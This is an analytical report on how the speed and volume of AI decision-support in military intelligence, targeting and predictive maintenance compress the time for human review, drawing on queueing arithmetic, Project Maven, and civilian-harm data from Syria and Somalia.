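# How the speed and volume of AI-assisted military work shrink the room for human review

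## What human review needs, and how faster machines use it up

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to inform decisions that people make. Software marks vehicles in drone footage, flags engine parts that are wearing out, proposes routes for fuel and ammunition, and suggests buildings or people to attack. These decision-support systems gather data and propose findings, options or targets, while a person keeps the formal authority to decide. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them.

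The main safeguard for a decision-support system is human review, in which a person checks a machine output before anyone acts on it or passes it to the next stage. Review takes time, and saving time is a major reason for buying the software. How much these two aims conflict can partly be calculated.

### The chain from sensing to action

Militaries often picture their work as a loop of four phases, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd named observe, orient, decide and act. As Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang explain in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), a force gathers information, makes sense of it, picks a course of action, carries it out and begins again. They say armies want AI because it promises to speed up the whole loop. The rate at which a force completes the loop is its tempo.

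The "kill chain" is a more detailed version for attacks. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an American think tank on air power, divides it into six steps: find a possible target, fix its location, track it, target it by matching a weapon to it and getting approval, engage it, and assess the result. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example from before the present wave of AI. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone reported Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber had new orders at 2:48 and had bombed the site by 3 p.m. That hour was not long enough to be right about who was there, and US troops captured Saddam alive that December.

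AI now does four kinds of work along this chain. It sifts intelligence, predicts equipment failures, plans supply and movement, and makes the first detection of possible targets. In a detection, a machine marks an object in imagery or other data as being of interest. This may lead to a target nomination, which is a proposal to attack a person, object or place, made before legal review and approval. These uses have real benefits. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025), lists quicker detection of threats, better-supplied forces and commanders who can build legal assessments into their plans. A UN information page, UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, adds that predictive maintenance can prevent equipment failures.

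The four kinds of work carry different dangers. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) criticise the debate mainly for overlooking this. They argue that a criticism of software that nominates targets may not apply to software that schedules repairs. But the kinds of work are connected. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that a tool for transport or intelligence can have a "cascading effect" on later decisions about force, and they cite an estimate that intelligence staff perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. The person who approves a strike can therefore take an unchecked mistake in a seemingly clerical output for established fact.

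### Approval and intervention

A person can approve a machine's proposal without being able to refuse it, because formal approval requires only a signature from someone with the right rank. Meaningful intervention requires a reviewer with the time, information, understanding and authority to change the outcome.

Writers on military AI differ slightly on what human review needs, but the three accounts discussed here all include time, explicitly or by implication. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, want reviewers to be able to judge whether the machine's interpretation of the data is true, foresee the effects of acting on it, and filter the machine's advice. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, lists training, time, authority and institutional support, without which judgment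 becomes "procedural". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) treats sufficient time and awareness of the system's limits as preconditions for human control.

Each condition can fail on its own. An officer with a free hour but only the machine's own cropped image has no information to check it against. An analyst who knows the neighbourhood well and doubts a target may lack the rank to stop the strike. Amoroso and colleagues describe another problem with authority. An officer who wrongly overrides the system is responsible for the error, but one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the machine.

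Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. People show it when they defer to a recommendation despite warning signs, or despite contrary information they could have looked up. Experimenters have studied it in aviation and other work under time pressure. Someone who trusts a highly accurate system nearly all the time may be right to do so, but checking whether a particular output is wrong takes effort and time.

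### Minutes per item

Review time per item is total reviewer hours divided by the number of items that need review:

review time per item = (reviewers × hours per reviewer) ÷ items

Suppose a cell has 20 reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift every day. Together they supply 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes, of review time a day. That allows an average of 14.4 minutes per item if 1,000 items arrive each day, but only 2.9 minutes if 5,000 arrive. The actual averages would be lower, because breaks, handovers and occasional system failures take up some of the 240 hours. The staffing and procedure are the same at both volumes, so an inspector who asked whether a human approves every item would get the same answer.

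Whether 2.9 minutes is enough depends on the item being reviewed. A reviewer can tell in that time whether a clear photograph shows a bus or a tank, but finding out who lives in a building takes far longer.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) expresses the same limit as an inequality, with patent offices, courts and scientific journals in mind. The number of items, multiplied by the time each needs at the required depth of review, must not exceed the reviewers' capacity. Above that limit, some items go unreviewed or all are reviewed less thoroughly, and in either case reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. The argument is theoretical, and Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis.

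Civilian work provides some evidence that less time leads to worse review. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual American patent examiners through promotions that each cut their hours per application by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. With less time, the examiners scrutinised less and granted more, and the extra patents were of below-average quality. Patent examination differs from military targeting, and promotion may change a person's habits in other ways too. But following the same people as their hours shrink is close to the ideal comparison, and reductions much smaller than the fivefold one in the example above were accompanied by a visible difference in review.

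### Why delay explodes near capacity

Dividing hours by items assumes that work arrives evenly. It doesn't. Reviewers are sometimes idle and sometimes behind, and they cannot save up the idle minutes for the next rush. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for a team that handles one item at a time, when items arrive at random and review times vary at random (strictly, when they follow an exponential distribution):

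average time in the system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

If a team can complete 10 reviews an hour and 5 items arrive each hour, the average item takes 12 minutes, including both the wait and the review. With 9 arrivals an hour it takes 1 hour, and with 9.9 it takes 10 hours. Raising arrivals by a tenth, from 9 to 9.9, therefore makes the total time ten times as long. At 10 arrivals an hour, the average wait grows without bound.

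Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general version to study office workers who check AI drafts. In their model, the wait is the product of congestion (the share of capacity in use divided by the share left free), variability, and the average time per job. At 9 arrivals an hour, congestion is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Variability is 1 under the simple assumptions above, and a review takes 6 minutes, so the wait is 9 × 1 × 6, or 54 minutes. The review itself brings the total to an hour.

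More variable job times can lengthen waits even when the average job gets shorter. Bartolucci and Vivo compare a manual job that takes an hour with an AI-assisted one that usually needs only a half-hour check, but in 15 per cent of cases an error slips through and comes back as long repair work. The AI-assisted job takes 0.85 hours on average. It still produces longer waits unless the team is already busy (above about 0.76 jobs an hour, in their example), because the occasional very long job holds up everything behind it.

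They also argue that a sensible reviewer checks less when the queue is long. Every minute on one draft delays all the others, so she raises the threshold of suspicion above which she checks a draft. In their formula, that threshold equals the value of her time divided by the product of how effective her checking is and how much harm an escaped error does. In one set of illustrative numbers, a shift towards riskier drafts raised the threshold from about 11 per cent to about 33 per cent, so a draft with a three-in-ten chance of being wrong would now go through unread. A rational reviewer would do this even without automation bias, or undue faith in the machine.

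In war, an error that escapes review can kill people. That should push the level back down, but only if whoever sets the pace counts those deaths as a harm, because the formula uses the organisation's own view of how much harm an error does.

### What gives when capacity runs out

Few targeting cells would let a sighting wait ten hours, since the vehicle would have driven off long before then. When items arrive faster than reviewers can check them, a cell has only five options: let the backlog grow, spend less time on each item, review a smaller share of them, add staff or slow the tempo of operations.

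If a proper review takes 10 minutes, the cell of 20 described earlier can review only 1,440 of its 5,000 daily items. The backlog will grow by 3,560 items a day unless the cell cuts each review to 2.9 minutes, or reviews 29 per cent of the items and either discards the rest or approves them without review. Alternatively, its commanders can add 50 reviewers or slow the flow to 1,440 items a day.

Some of these are easier than others. Adding reviewers takes a budget and training, and slowing the flow takes a commander who will defend the decision. But no one has to order reviewers to spend fewer minutes on each item, because that happens when they try to clear the list before the end of the shift. It is therefore the most likely of the five to happen unannounced, and it is hard to see in records that log approvals but not how long they took.

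More staff may not solve the problem for long. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. However, he restricts the argument to institutions that must take whatever outsiders send them, and excludes cases such as a hospital that controls its own caseload. A force that owns both the sensors and the detection software looks more like the hospital, because it can choose how much to send to its reviewers. Overload is then, to a considerable degree, the force's own decision.

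### How review becomes the bottleneck

Faster data work also makes review a larger share of the cycle, which changes how review looks to a commander in a hurry. Suppose preparing the data on one target takes 10 hours and reviewing it takes 1. Review is then 9 per cent of an 11-hour cycle. If software cuts the data work to 6 minutes, the same one-hour review is 91 per cent of a 66-minute cycle.

Review takes no longer than before, but it now makes up much more of the cycle. Halving it used to shorten the cycle by less than 5 per cent, too little to justify a dispute with the lawyers. Now it shortens the cycle by 45 per cent, and no other cut would save a comparable amount of time. The software also raises the volume of cases. In the 10 hours that data staff used to spend preparing one case, they can now prepare 100, which need 100 hours of review.

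Bartolucci and Vivo describe this shift in software companies, where the hard limit moves from writing code to checking it. Wood and colleagues expect that commanders of AI-piloted military aircraft may come to be seen as a "temporal bottleneck", with pressure to reduce their contribution.

Some writers would accept much of that pressure. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, argues that direct human control cancels the advantage of machine speed against an enemy who is also trying to decide faster, so people should command the mission instead of controlling each action. The argument has some force, since officers have always delegated and no general approves every shot. But a general who delegates to a captain relies on the captain to notice if the target is the wrong building. If nobody checks the machine's individual outputs, that step no longer has human review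 in the sense used here, and the case for removing that review has to rest on how reliable the machine is.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's reliability is easy to misjudge when the thing it looks for is rare. A false alarm is an output that flags something that is not there or is not as described. Suppose a region contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real military targets. A detector flags 90 per cent of the real targets and only 5 per cent of the other 9,900 objects. It therefore produces 90 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so about 85 per cent of its 585 flags are wrong.

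The detector is working normally. Its 5 per cent error rate produces many false flags because it applies to a very large number of harmless objects. The detector also misses 10 real targets, and reviewers cannot find these by checking the 585 flags, however carefully.

Reviewers must therefore reject more than five flags for every one they approve. If they approve all 90 real targets but, for lack of time, also approve one false alarm in ten, the approved list contains about 50 false targets, more than a third of the total. Most people would call these reviewers careful, since they rejected nine false alarms out of ten. A better detector helps a lot. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent there would be 99 false flags instead of 495, though they would still slightly outnumber the 90 real ones.

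### Who sets the clock

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time scarcity inherent in a situation from time scarcity that an organisation induces. Nuclear warning is their example of the first kind, because a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact and no procedure at the receiving end can extend that time. The second kind arises when superiors expect people to keep pace with the machine's output. For this, the chapter points to press accounts of Israeli targeting in Gaza.

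One way to tell whether a shortage of review time is imposed or self-created is to ask what would happen if the reviewer took another ten minutes. When a missile is in flight, the delay leaves less time to respond. But if the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, often the only result is fewer approvals that day.

Many cases fall between imposed and chosen scarcity of time. A wanted man seen entering a house may leave it. A force may also hurry because it expects its enemy to hurry, and each side then faces time pressure imposed by the other, although they created it together. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, repeats a worry common in the literature that time pressure and complexity may make oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful". The remedies still depend on the source of the pressure. A reviewer facing an enemy's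 missile needs better preparation and better tools, while a commander can withdraw a quota.

### Whether the saved time can go to review

The time AI saves upstream can go to the reviewers, so this arithmetic doesn't show that AI must reduce human review. In the bottleneck example, the force could keep its 11-hour cycle and spend 10.9 hours of it on review instead of one. It could also allow three hours for review and still finish in less than a third of the old time.

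The detector can also give reviewers more time for each object. Without it, the cell of 20 would have to look through all 10,000 objects in a day, at 1.4 minutes each, whereas with it they have 585 flags to review and nearly 25 minutes for each. Bartolucci and Vivo find something similar in their queues: when a manual team is close to overload, AI assistance can shorten the waits considerably. This holds only if checking the output, plus the expected work of repairing errors that escape, takes less human time than doing the job by hand, which a fast first draft does not guarantee.

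Nuclear warning shows why the condition matters. Advocates of AI there say that faster processing of sensor data would give leaders more of their half hour to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that checking the machine may use up the time saved. Good test results measure how often a system is right in general, but they don't settle whether it is right about this launch. Such systems can also make mistakes that no human observer would make, and it is often unclear how they reached their answer. The reply is persuasive when a single false alarm could start a nuclear war, but weaker for an engine part, which a mechanic can take out and inspect.

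How much of the saved time reviewers keep also depends on how much more the force uses its machines to search. If it points the same detector at ten times as many objects, with the same proportion of real targets among them, reviewers receive 5,850 flags a day and their time for each falls from 25 minutes to about two and a half. The force would find 900 real targets instead of 90, and a commander might well think that worthwhile.

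## Intelligence gathering: drone video, satellite images and reports made without human hands

During the counter-terrorism campaigns after 2001, the US armed forces collected drone videos, satellite photographs and recordings of intercepted communications faster than analysts could review them, as Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* recounts. They turned to machine detection because of this backlog. In 2017 Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created a task force on "algorithmic warfare". Its Project Maven used computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) to make a first pass through the material and help people decide what to look at.

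Maven started as a small "pathfinder" for Air Force special operations, according to Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*. Google was an early partner but left after staff protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, has run the image-recognition part since January 2023. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the command software that uses the image-recognition part's detections, developed alongside it.

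### From frames to detections

A video is a sequence of still frames, and a computer vision model treats each frame as a grid of numbers. People first label old footage by drawing a box round each truck or boat and naming it. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal settings until the model's boxes and names closely match the human ones. Engineers then run the model on new footage, a step they call inference. The model draws its own boxes, each with a name and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Every box that scores above a chosen level becomes a detection. Other software can link detections from frame to frame and work out where the object is on a map.

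Objects can be hard to find in satellite images because they take up so little of the picture. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until late 2025, compared the task with checking faces at an airport passport gate. A traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the gate camera's view, while the objects his agency looks for fill about 0.02 per cent of a satellite image. In an image 10,000 pixels wide and 10,000 high, such an object would be about 140 pixels across, and its owner may have tried to hide it.

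Models also do worse in places that differ from their training footage. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in her 2026 book *Project Maven* that the first Maven models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays these figures from an investigation by the news site The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war. Airwars' earlier investigation, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as obstacles and also reports accuracy below 30 per cent in desert such as western Iraq.

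Low accuracy here could mean either that most flags were wrong or that the models missed most objects. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the aims Maven has helped to achieve, but it gives no test results.

### What the threshold decides

Someone has to choose the confidence threshold, the score above which a box becomes a detection. The table shows how this choice might affect the results from a day's imagery containing 100 missile launchers. The figures are invented and are based on one minute of review per flag.

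| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 200 | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 2,000 | about 35 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 finds 12 more launchers but adds about 30 hours of review, or two and a half hours for each extra launcher. The extra review may be worthwhile if a launcher is about to fire. But if reviewers have only five hours in total, they have less than nine seconds for each flag at the lower threshold and may fail to catch many of the 2,000 false alarms.

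A better model improves every row of the table, but someone still has to choose which row to use. A manager with too few reviewers can shorten the queue at once by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more launchers, and those won't be on any reviewer's list. A score of 0.9 also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is right nine times in ten, especially in terrain it was not trained on.

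### What people miss

Computer vision mainly lowers the risk that something important happens in view of a camera and nobody notices. Whitworth told Defense One that he worried more about the threats his analysts might miss than about those he knew of. There are too few analysts to look at everything, and they get tired. Psychologists have known since British research on radar watchkeeping in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. Software doesn't tire, and it can search stretches of land or sea that analysts wouldn't have time to cover.

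The public evidence for the benefit is mostly about speed. Markham (2026), in *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham*, told a congressional subcommittee that military commands report finding objects of interest up to 80 per cent faster with Maven "in some cases". Markham is NGA's deputy director and was speaking to legislators who oversee the agency, so these are probably its best cases. Whitworth reported that latency, the time between an object's appearance and its detection, fell by 80 per cent in one year. He told The Cipher Brief that the speed of inference is the best measure of how good a year the agency has had. A model that became faster but no more accurate would still do well on that measure.

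NGA has given at least one figure for errors. In a May 2025 speech, Vice Admiral Whitworth said that a system for maritime safety messages had cut data-entry errors by 35 per cent while shortening the work (Whitworth 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). Data-entry errors are easier to count than mistakes in identifying a half-hidden vehicle.

### Millions of detections a day

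In the same speech, Whitworth said that NGA gets "millions of detects" a day, which means at least two million. Markham puts the agency's workforce at over 15,000. If 15,000 people each spent an eight-hour day reviewing two million detections between them, they would have 3.6 minutes for each one. With a tenth as many people, it would be about 22 seconds.

Many detections don't need close examination, since a parked truck can produce a new one every time a satellite passes. People outside NGA also look at detections, as Maven had more than 30,000 active users across the armed forces by March 2026. But people can closely examine only some of the detections, and software increasingly chooses which ones.

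Bredenkamp (2026), Whitworth's successor as director, says in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Markham says that automated tools at the agency's regional data hubs now do about 30 per cent of basic analytic work. If that share currently applies across the agency, and basic work grows in step with the data, the tools would have to do about 77 per cent of it after a tripling to keep the analysts' workload at its current level. Giving analysts more time per image would require an even higher share.

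Breaking Defense (2026) reported in May that NGA was finishing a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization". The agency's commercial chief says that AI is used in 85 to 90 per cent of the contracts awarded so far under Luno, a programme for buying commercial image analysis (Defense Daily, *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*).

Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, described how the agency's analysts work in June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. Analysts first run computer vision on images to help them decide which ones to look at. They then work out what the objects in those images mean, and their observations go back into the AI systems to improve them.

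Under this routine, the analyst can catch the software's false alarms more easily than its misses, because she sees the images it flags and is least likely to open those in which it found nothing. Her feedback can make this worse. If her corrections come mostly from flagged images, the model gets better at detecting what it already finds and learns little about what it overlooks. A simple remedy is to have analysts search a random sample of unflagged images, though this means spending many hours looking at empty fields.

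### Reports with no human hands

In Baker's account a person still interprets the image, but Whitworth had already said in June 2025 that NGA was circulating intelligence reports that no person had worked on. Each carries a standard template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). As Breaking Defense reported, he said that "no human hands" take part in making the reports, and that commanders, the secretary of defense and the president need to know this when they read one.

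The label distinguishes exploitation, which means working out what an image shows, from dissemination, which means sending the result to the people who need it. A matrix on the label shows which of these a machine did. Software that only sends out an analyst's report of a missile launcher might send it to the wrong people, whereas software that identifies the launcher itself might have mistaken a lorry for one.

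Software fills in the label from data about each product, and NGA would not release the template or the full wording. By Whitworth's description, the label shows a commander how much of the report machines produced. He did not mention an error rate for that type of object and terrain, the confidence score, or whether a second source agrees. A commander would need at least some of these to judge how far to trust the report.

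The label is still useful, because without it a reader could mistake a machine's guess for an analyst's finding. But it shifts the checking from an analyst who interprets images for a living to a reader who probably doesn't. Whitworth hoped readers would "assess and possibly ask additional questions". A commander who has doubts will usually have to send the question back to an analyst and wait for the review that the agency skipped. Reports that look plausible are unlikely to get that review, even when they are wrong.

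Senior readers are short of time too. In May 2025, while discussing products for Cabinet-level readers, Whitworth said that NGA's rate of key publications had risen nearly eightfold in three years. He attributed the rise to world events and did not credit AI. A reader with no extra time now has about an eighth as much for each report.

Whitworth did not want every final judgment left to machines. He said a human "may" have to double-check a model's output in targeting, warning and safe navigation, which he calls the core of his agency's work. The word "may" leaves room for exceptions even in those three areas.

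Under a pilot scheme, NGA checks AI models against set standards and accredits those that pass. It had accredited two by May 2025. Accreditation can catch a poor model before thousands of people rely on it, but it has to keep pace with tools such as GAMBLER, which lets troops train a new model in the field in hours or days instead of months.

Neither Markham nor Bredenkamp mentioned the machine-generated label in their 2026 testimony, and it is unclear how widely it has been used since Whitworth left. Both said that detection software helps analysts. Bredenkamp said that it lets them "rapidly triage, exploit and disseminate intelligence", which covers every step from choosing an image to sending out the report.

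### Barisha, October 2019

In late October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from an olive press. Most US surveillance was trained on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the AI system Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm, and his left hand was partly disabled.

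The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's role became known only in 2026, through Manson's book, so the evidence for it is one journalist's reporting about a secret operation. The survivor's account of the strike itself has been public since 2019.

If the account is right, computer vision correctly detected a vehicle but did not establish who was in it. The detection removed the danger that a carload of fighters might approach unseen, but the commander then had to work out who was inside while the raid was under way. Whitworth says he always looks for several sources that agree before making a positive identification. Shabibi's narrative goes straight from the detection to the order to attack, so a reader can't tell what other information the commander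 had or how long he considered it.

Time may have been short. A car near a raid can carry gunmen, and soldiers could have died if the commander had waited to find out. But without the detection, the commander might never have had to decide about this car. The detection would count as a success in a test that measured only correct detections.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike can't show whether AI changed the overall level of harm. The Intercept and Airwars tried to find out by looking at Somalia, where the United States had been fighting the insurgent group al-Shabaab for over a decade. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the article, cites Manson's reporting that Maven reached Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. Maven's first models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the poor results in new terrain may not apply there.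 Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

The investigation compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The table shows its figures as reported by Bot Mutiny, along with deaths per strike calculated from those figures. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, quotes the same minimum of 79 deaths from The Intercept.

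| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths rose by 54. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the extra deaths and the higher rate for the other 19. If only the rate had risen and the number of strikes had stayed at 64, there would have been about 8 more deaths. The remaining 11 arise because both rose together, and they can be attributed to either increase. The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the rise whichever way those 11 are counted.

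The higher rate could also be due to chance. About 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) were harmful in one period, and about 31 of 153 (one in five) in the other. If every strike had carried the same risk, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in four. The harmful strikes did not become deadlier either, killing between two and three people on average in both periods.

### Why the figures don't settle the cause

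US policy changed in the same year. In March 2017, according to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This removed an Obama-era rule that required near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military increased its use of private contractors. These changes could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without computer vision.

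The March date also means that about nine of the 24 months "before Maven" already fell under the looser rules, so the earlier figures don't reflect the stricter rules alone. Monthly figures would show when any rise began, and Maven can't explain one that began in the spring of 2017.

Over a longer period, the number of strikes changed with the president. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. Maven became an established programme under Biden, yet strikes fell by three-quarters. They rose again after Trump returned, and US Africa Command had counted at least 104 in 2026 by 1 December, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), a news report on Antiwar.com.

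This is good evidence that Maven alone does not set the number of strikes, but it doesn't rule out that Maven contributed to the rise after 2017. Looser rules let a force attack more of the targets it finds, and detection software helps it find more. The Intercept notes that a programme meant to find targets and speed up attacks would be expected to increase strikes. Some of the 35 deaths associated with the volume of strikes could therefore be due to AI as well as to policy, and the totals can't separate the two.

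The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 for incidents that US forces have confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. The minimums for the two periods add up to 104, so they probably include some reports with weaker support. Airwars' Somalia data also covers US ground operations, which makes its totals hard to compare with counts of air strikes alone. US forces have acknowledged only five deaths. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that looser targeting standards may also lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. In 2025, Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, so outsiders will find it harder to repeat the comparison for the current campaign.

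Supporters of the software face the same gaps in the evidence. Palantir told the investigators that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Intercept found no evidence that AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Maven may have prevented some mistakes while the new rules caused others, but figures like these could not show whether this happened.

To compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, researchers would need to know which strikes used it, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. The military may not always know either. In February 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, on a night when US forces hit more than 85 targets. The chief technology officer of US Central Command said that month that computer vision had helped to identify targets for the strikes. When Airwars and The Independent asked about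 al-Rawi, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used at any point in the targeting. The command then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer had described. If that is true, its own staff could not compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not.

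## Predicting equipment failure: fewer breakdowns, more warnings to judge

Aircraft maintenance should be well suited to human review because a mechanic, unlike an analyst watching drone video, can take out a suspect part and inspect it.

In predictive maintenance, a force uses sensor readings and past records to judge when a part will need work. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), a review by the US Congress's audit office, compares it with two older approaches. In reactive maintenance, crews wait until something breaks, while in preventive maintenance they follow a schedule, such as replacing a tyre every 30,000 miles or three years whatever its condition. With a good forecast, they could use most of the tyre's life and still replace it before it bursts. The Pentagon spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining weapon systems and issued its first predictive maintenance policy in 2002.

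### From sensor reading to decision

Sensors on the aircraft log readings such as vibration and temperature, while maintainers log repairs and the parts they remove. Analysts match the readings to the failures that followed, then build a model that estimates how much longer a part will last or how likely it is to fail within a given period.

The simplest model uses only age. Suppose 80 per cent of gearboxes of one type survive 1,000 flight hours and 72 per cent survive 1,100. For a gearbox that has already reached 1,000 hours:

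chance of failure in the next 100 hours = 1 − (0.72 ÷ 0.80) = 10 per cent

Sensor readings refine the estimate. If this gearbox vibrates unusually strongly, the model compares it with others that vibrated in the same way, and the chance of failure might rise to 40 per cent. GAO points out that the calculation may or may not involve AI.

Someone also has to choose the threshold at which the estimate triggers a warning. For each warning, a maintainer decides whether to pull the part, inspect it or let the aircraft keep flying. Many aircraft also carry diagnostic software, which reports faults that have already occurred, and its warnings compete for the same maintainers' attention.

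It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a forecast was right. If a mechanic replaces a gearbox that had a 40 per cent chance of failing, nobody will see whether it would have failed. A workshop can check the gearbox for cracks, but the result helps improve the model only if someone has recorded that a forecast prompted the removal. In 2022 the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported that the department had no standard way to identify parts removed because of a forecast, and that it lacked accurate data and algorithms for making forecasts.

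### Accidents that may not have happened

The services gave GAO several examples of success. Sensors on an Army Apache helicopter detected a malfunction in the nose gearbox, which might have failed within a few hours. The responsible commander said the early detection may have saved two lives and the aircraft. The Navy and Marine Corps began using forecasts on their H-1 helicopters in fiscal year 2016. They estimate that replacing cracked or contaminated bearings and other faulty components early has prevented 29 emergency landings.

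Crews of the Navy's F/A-18 jets and their variants sometimes perform worse in flight because they get too little oxygen or the cabin loses pressure. Such episodes rose from 13 in fiscal 2010 to 165 in fiscal 2017. The Navy reports that they fell by about 80 per cent after it introduced a predictive tool in 2019.

The Air Force started later, in 2016, and has reported smaller gains. It tried forecasts on a few components of the KC-135 tanker in 2019 and expanded the effort in 2021. It says forecasts eliminated 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance on eight C-5 cargo aircraft in less than two years, or about ten hours per aircraft.

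These are the services' own figures, and some are estimates of events that never happened. The Navy's before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes. Army officials told GAO they had examples of success but not enough data to show cause and effect. The physical evidence is stronger because mechanics can directly observe a fault such as a cracked bearing.

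By January 2026, GAO had closed nine of its 16 recommendations. The Navy had adopted specific measures of success and a way to report them, but GAO's recommendations on both points remained open for the Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps. The Army expected to work on its measures in 2027.

### What a warning is worth

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose, with invented figures throughout, that a fuel pump failing in service costs $200,000 in damage and lost flights. Replacing it early costs $20,000, which is wasted if the pump was sound. An inspection costs $400, for four hours of a maintainer's time at $100 an hour. To keep the example simple, we assume an inspection always reveals whether the pump is about to fail.

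If p is the chance of failure, the average costs are:

- fly on: p × $200,000
- inspect first: $400 + p × $20,000
- pull the pump at once: $20,000

| Chance of failure | Fly on | Inspect first | Pull at once | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $200 | $420 | $20,000 | Fly on |
| 1% | $2,000 | $600 | $20,000 | Inspect |
| 15% | $30,000 | $3,400 | $20,000 | Inspect |
| 99% | $198,000 | $20,200 | $20,000 | Pull |

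If inspection were impossible, the maintainer should pull any pump with more than a 10 per cent chance of failing ($20,000 ÷ $200,000). If she can inspect a pump for $400, she should inspect every pump with more than about a 0.22 per cent chance of failing, which is $400 ÷ ($200,000 − $20,000). Right at that threshold, she would inspect about 450 pumps to find one that was going to fail. A sensible threshold can therefore produce warnings that are nearly all false but all still worth checking.

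This holds only while she has time to spare. If the workshop is full, the four hours she spends on a pump are taken from a jet that is already grounded, and each hour might be worth $2,500 instead of $100. The inspection then costs $10,000, and the threshold for inspecting rises to 5.6 per cent. By the same logic, Bartolucci and Vivo's office workers check less as the queue grows. A force that loses mechanics can therefore miss more failures even if its model stays the same. The four services had about 29,000 fewer uniformed maintainers in fiscal 2021 than in 2007, according to GAO, and they describe those who remain as overburdened.

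A failure that could kill the crew needs its own threshold. If such a failure cost $20 million, the $400 inspection would be worthwhile once the risk reached about one in 50,000.

### A false alarm every flight hour

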